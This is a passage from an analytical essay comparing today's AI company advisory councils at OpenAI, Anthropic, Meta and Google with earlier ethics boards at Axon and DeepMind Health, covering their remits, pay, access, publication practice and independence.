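The clearest difference is in what the companies ask their advisers to do. Axon's board judged a product in four steps. Members described a possible use, weighed its benefits, weighed its costs and then looked for ways to improve the design. They sometimes stopped at the second step because they could not identify a meaningful benefit, so advising Axon not to build a product was a normal outcome. Anthropic, by contrast, asked its national security advisers to help find and develop government applications, and Meta asked for advice on growth.

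However, advisers sometimes go beyond the question they are asked. The well-being council objected to adult mode, and AGMAI began its advice by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The earlier boards also gave practical help with products. Consultants hired by DeepMind's reviewers pointed out that clinicians could not use the Streams screens while wearing surgical gloves, and Axon's board proposed products that would make policing more transparent.

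### Terms, pay and access

Apart from OpenAI's nonprofit commission, which had a 90-day deadline, none of the newer councils has published a term of office. Members of Google's earlier board were due to serve for 2019. DeepMind's reviewers began with one-year terms but found these too short for such a complicated subject. They proposed staggered three-year terms, which would prevent the company from replacing everyone at once.

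DeepMind kept control of membership. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) described arrangements under which its chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision.

AGMAI's members are unpaid, as DeepMind's reviewers were. The reviewers had treated this as a sign of independence, but after a year they said it was unsustainable. Some were losing money, and people without a generous employer could not give enough time. They proposed paying each reviewer £6,157 a year, with more for the chair. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Paying advisers gives them something to lose by annoying the company, but an unpaid board may attract only people with secure jobs.

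DeepMind's reviewers had better access than most of the newer councils are known to have. They signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak freely to the press. They also had a budget to check what the company told them, and could hire lawyers, security testers and specialists in how people use equipment without DeepMind's approval, which they did. OpenAI's nonprofit commission could question the company's senior researchers, but that reveals less than having a tester look for weaknesses in the software.

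Members of Axon's ethics board signed confidentiality agreements that barred them from discussing a product while Axon was developing it but let them discuss it once the company made it public. They reported that Axon had never refused a request for information. A similar rule might have let the well-being council criticise adult mode openly, because Sam Altman had already announced the plan on X. The council's confidentiality terms are not public.

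The reviewers had good access, but they did not have influence over everything. In both reports they complained that DeepMind had not explained its relationship with Google clearly enough to the public. Five months after the second complaint, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the health unit to Google. It is unclear whether DeepMind had consulted the reviewers, though they would have been well placed to warn that patients might object.

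### Publication and replies

The councils at Meta and Anthropic and OpenAI's well-being council have published less than the boards at DeepMind and Axon. DeepMind's reviewers posted the hospital contracts and the reports they had commissioned along with their own findings. Axon's board was drafting a public report on the drone when the company made its announcement, and the members who resigned finished the report. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* explains for the first time why they voted against the trial.

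OpenAI's nonprofit commission and AGMAI are exceptions to the newer pattern. Google's council closed without publishing anything, while AGMAI posted detailed recommendations eight days after announcing its formation. DeepMind's reviewers took about 17 months to produce their first report, and Axon's board took 14 months from its first meeting. AGMAI's speed mattered because OpenAI was about to release the results in question.

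DeepMind also came closest to accepting a duty to respond. The 2018 report includes its answers to many of the 2017 recommendations, so readers can compare the two. For example, the reviewers had asked DeepMind to publish all future contracts with public bodies, and it replied that it had posted its agreements with two more hospital trusts. After security testers found minor weaknesses in its software, the company limited login attempts and planned similar limits elsewhere. It answered the second report in the month the report appeared. In that reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

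In return, DeepMind asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report. The notice gave the company time to prepare a reply but no right to stop publication. OpenAI could offer its well-being council the same terms without exposing much confidential information, because most of the council's subjects are already public.

### Why companies changed the design

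No company has publicly explained the change, which may not have been deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic ran none of the earlier boards, so they may just have asked for the help they needed. But anyone setting up a council after 2019 would have known that Google had dissolved its own that year.

A general ethics council raises the question of whose ethics it will apply. According to Bryson, Google wanted a wide range of views and people who would say exactly what they thought, which helps explain why it chose at least one member whose opinions many employees could not accept. Specialists advising on a single product are less likely to cause such a dispute, because their views on immigration, for example, have little bearing on how to word an alert to parents. Advisers with a narrow subject can still be controversial. Meta's four strategy advisers drew much criticism in 2024 for all being white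 men.

Axon is better evidence that a revolt can change a board's design, because the old board and its replacement belong to the same company. Three months after the resignations, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads the new council, and its operating principles and reports are not on Axon's website, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The old board's reports had apparently disappeared from the site too. Axon has not said that it wanted to prevent another public revolt, but members who see fewer products and publish nothing would find it harder to stage one.

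Regulators probably had more influence on OpenAI's nonprofit commission than on any other council, because the company needed California's approval to restructure. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the lawsuits over ChatGPT came too late to be the original reason for the well-being council, though the lawsuits may explain why its advice stays private.

Reviewers can publish their findings even when the company is in legal trouble. DeepMind's reviewers worked while the British data protection regulator was investigating how the Royal Free hospital trust in London had shared patient records with the company. They commissioned their own legal opinion and published it with their first report. According to the opinion, DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, and the regulator reached the same conclusion. DeepMind might have been less comfortable with an opinion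 that blamed it.

Government sales are a good explanation for Anthropic's national security council, which the company formed the month after winning a Pentagon contract. A company bidding for such work has little reason to ask a panel whether it should sell to the military at all. Axon also sells to the state, and its ethics board caused it this kind of trouble. Members kept telling the company that its real customers were the communities under police surveillance, not the police departments that bought the equipment. Government sales do not explain the councils of economists or mathematicians.

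The last explanation is that laws and internal committees now cover some of the old boards' work. Axon's board said ethics boards were especially important while governments did not regulate AI. California and the European Union now have AI safety laws, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The companies may therefore see less need for a separate panel to judge whether a model is acceptable. However, those laws and committees concentrate on catastrophic risks, so an ethics board could still consider questions such as whether a chatbot should encourage romantic attachment.

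### Are the councils mainly reputation cover?

Critics suspect that many councils exist mainly to protect the company's reputation, because a company gains credibility as soon as it names its advisers. Narrow remits could make this problem worse. For example, appointing a respected child psychologist makes a chatbot look safer for teenagers, even if the company never asks her whether teenagers should use it.

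People who served on or worked with the earlier boards have made a related criticism. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up boards to address their own products' harms was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, thought ethics was valuable but said "law needs to be a backstop", because commercial pressure can easily override non-binding advice.

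The charge that companies create councils to improve their image best fits Anthropic's national security council. Dario Amodei cited its members to show that the company worked with both political parties, and none of the council's advice has become public. The charge only partly fits OpenAI's nonprofit commission, whose timing suited the company but whose report was serious and led to a fund for community groups. It fits Google's council and Meta's strategy group poorly, because both brought their companies more criticism than praise. Google could have avoided the criticism by consulting the same eight people privately.

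Defenders of the newer design reply that narrow expertise produces advice a company can use. Engineers told to respect human dignity must still work out how to do so, while a psychologist can rewrite the alert that a frightened parent will receive. Two examples from OpenAI also support this reply. Clinicians' judgments contributed to measurable changes in ChatGPT's answers, and the company began disclosing how many problems its model had attempted after AGMAI asked for that number.

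Companies were already benefiting from specialised advice before 2024, as the two earlier boards that lasted were both specialised. Members of Axon's board worried that a tool for collecting evidence from social media could expose people's private posts and pass deepfakes to the police. Axon then disconnected the tool from its platform for evidence from the public, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

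Many of these changes cost little, so they are limited evidence of a council's independence. Axon's board made a more demanding request in 2019. It concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify using on police body cameras, and asked the company not to develop products that match faces to a database. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The company gave up a product that some police forces might have bought, although it had told the board that none of its staff were working on one at the time.

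That decision lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that can recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the trial early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board who had resigned over the drones, wanted Axon to publish evidence of that improvement.

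OpenAI has consulted its well-being council earlier on some features than on others. Axon's board had advised other companies to involve their advisers before they start designing a product, while changes are still easy to make and the company can still drop the idea. OpenAI did something close to this with parental controls, but it told the council about adult mode only after deciding to go ahead.
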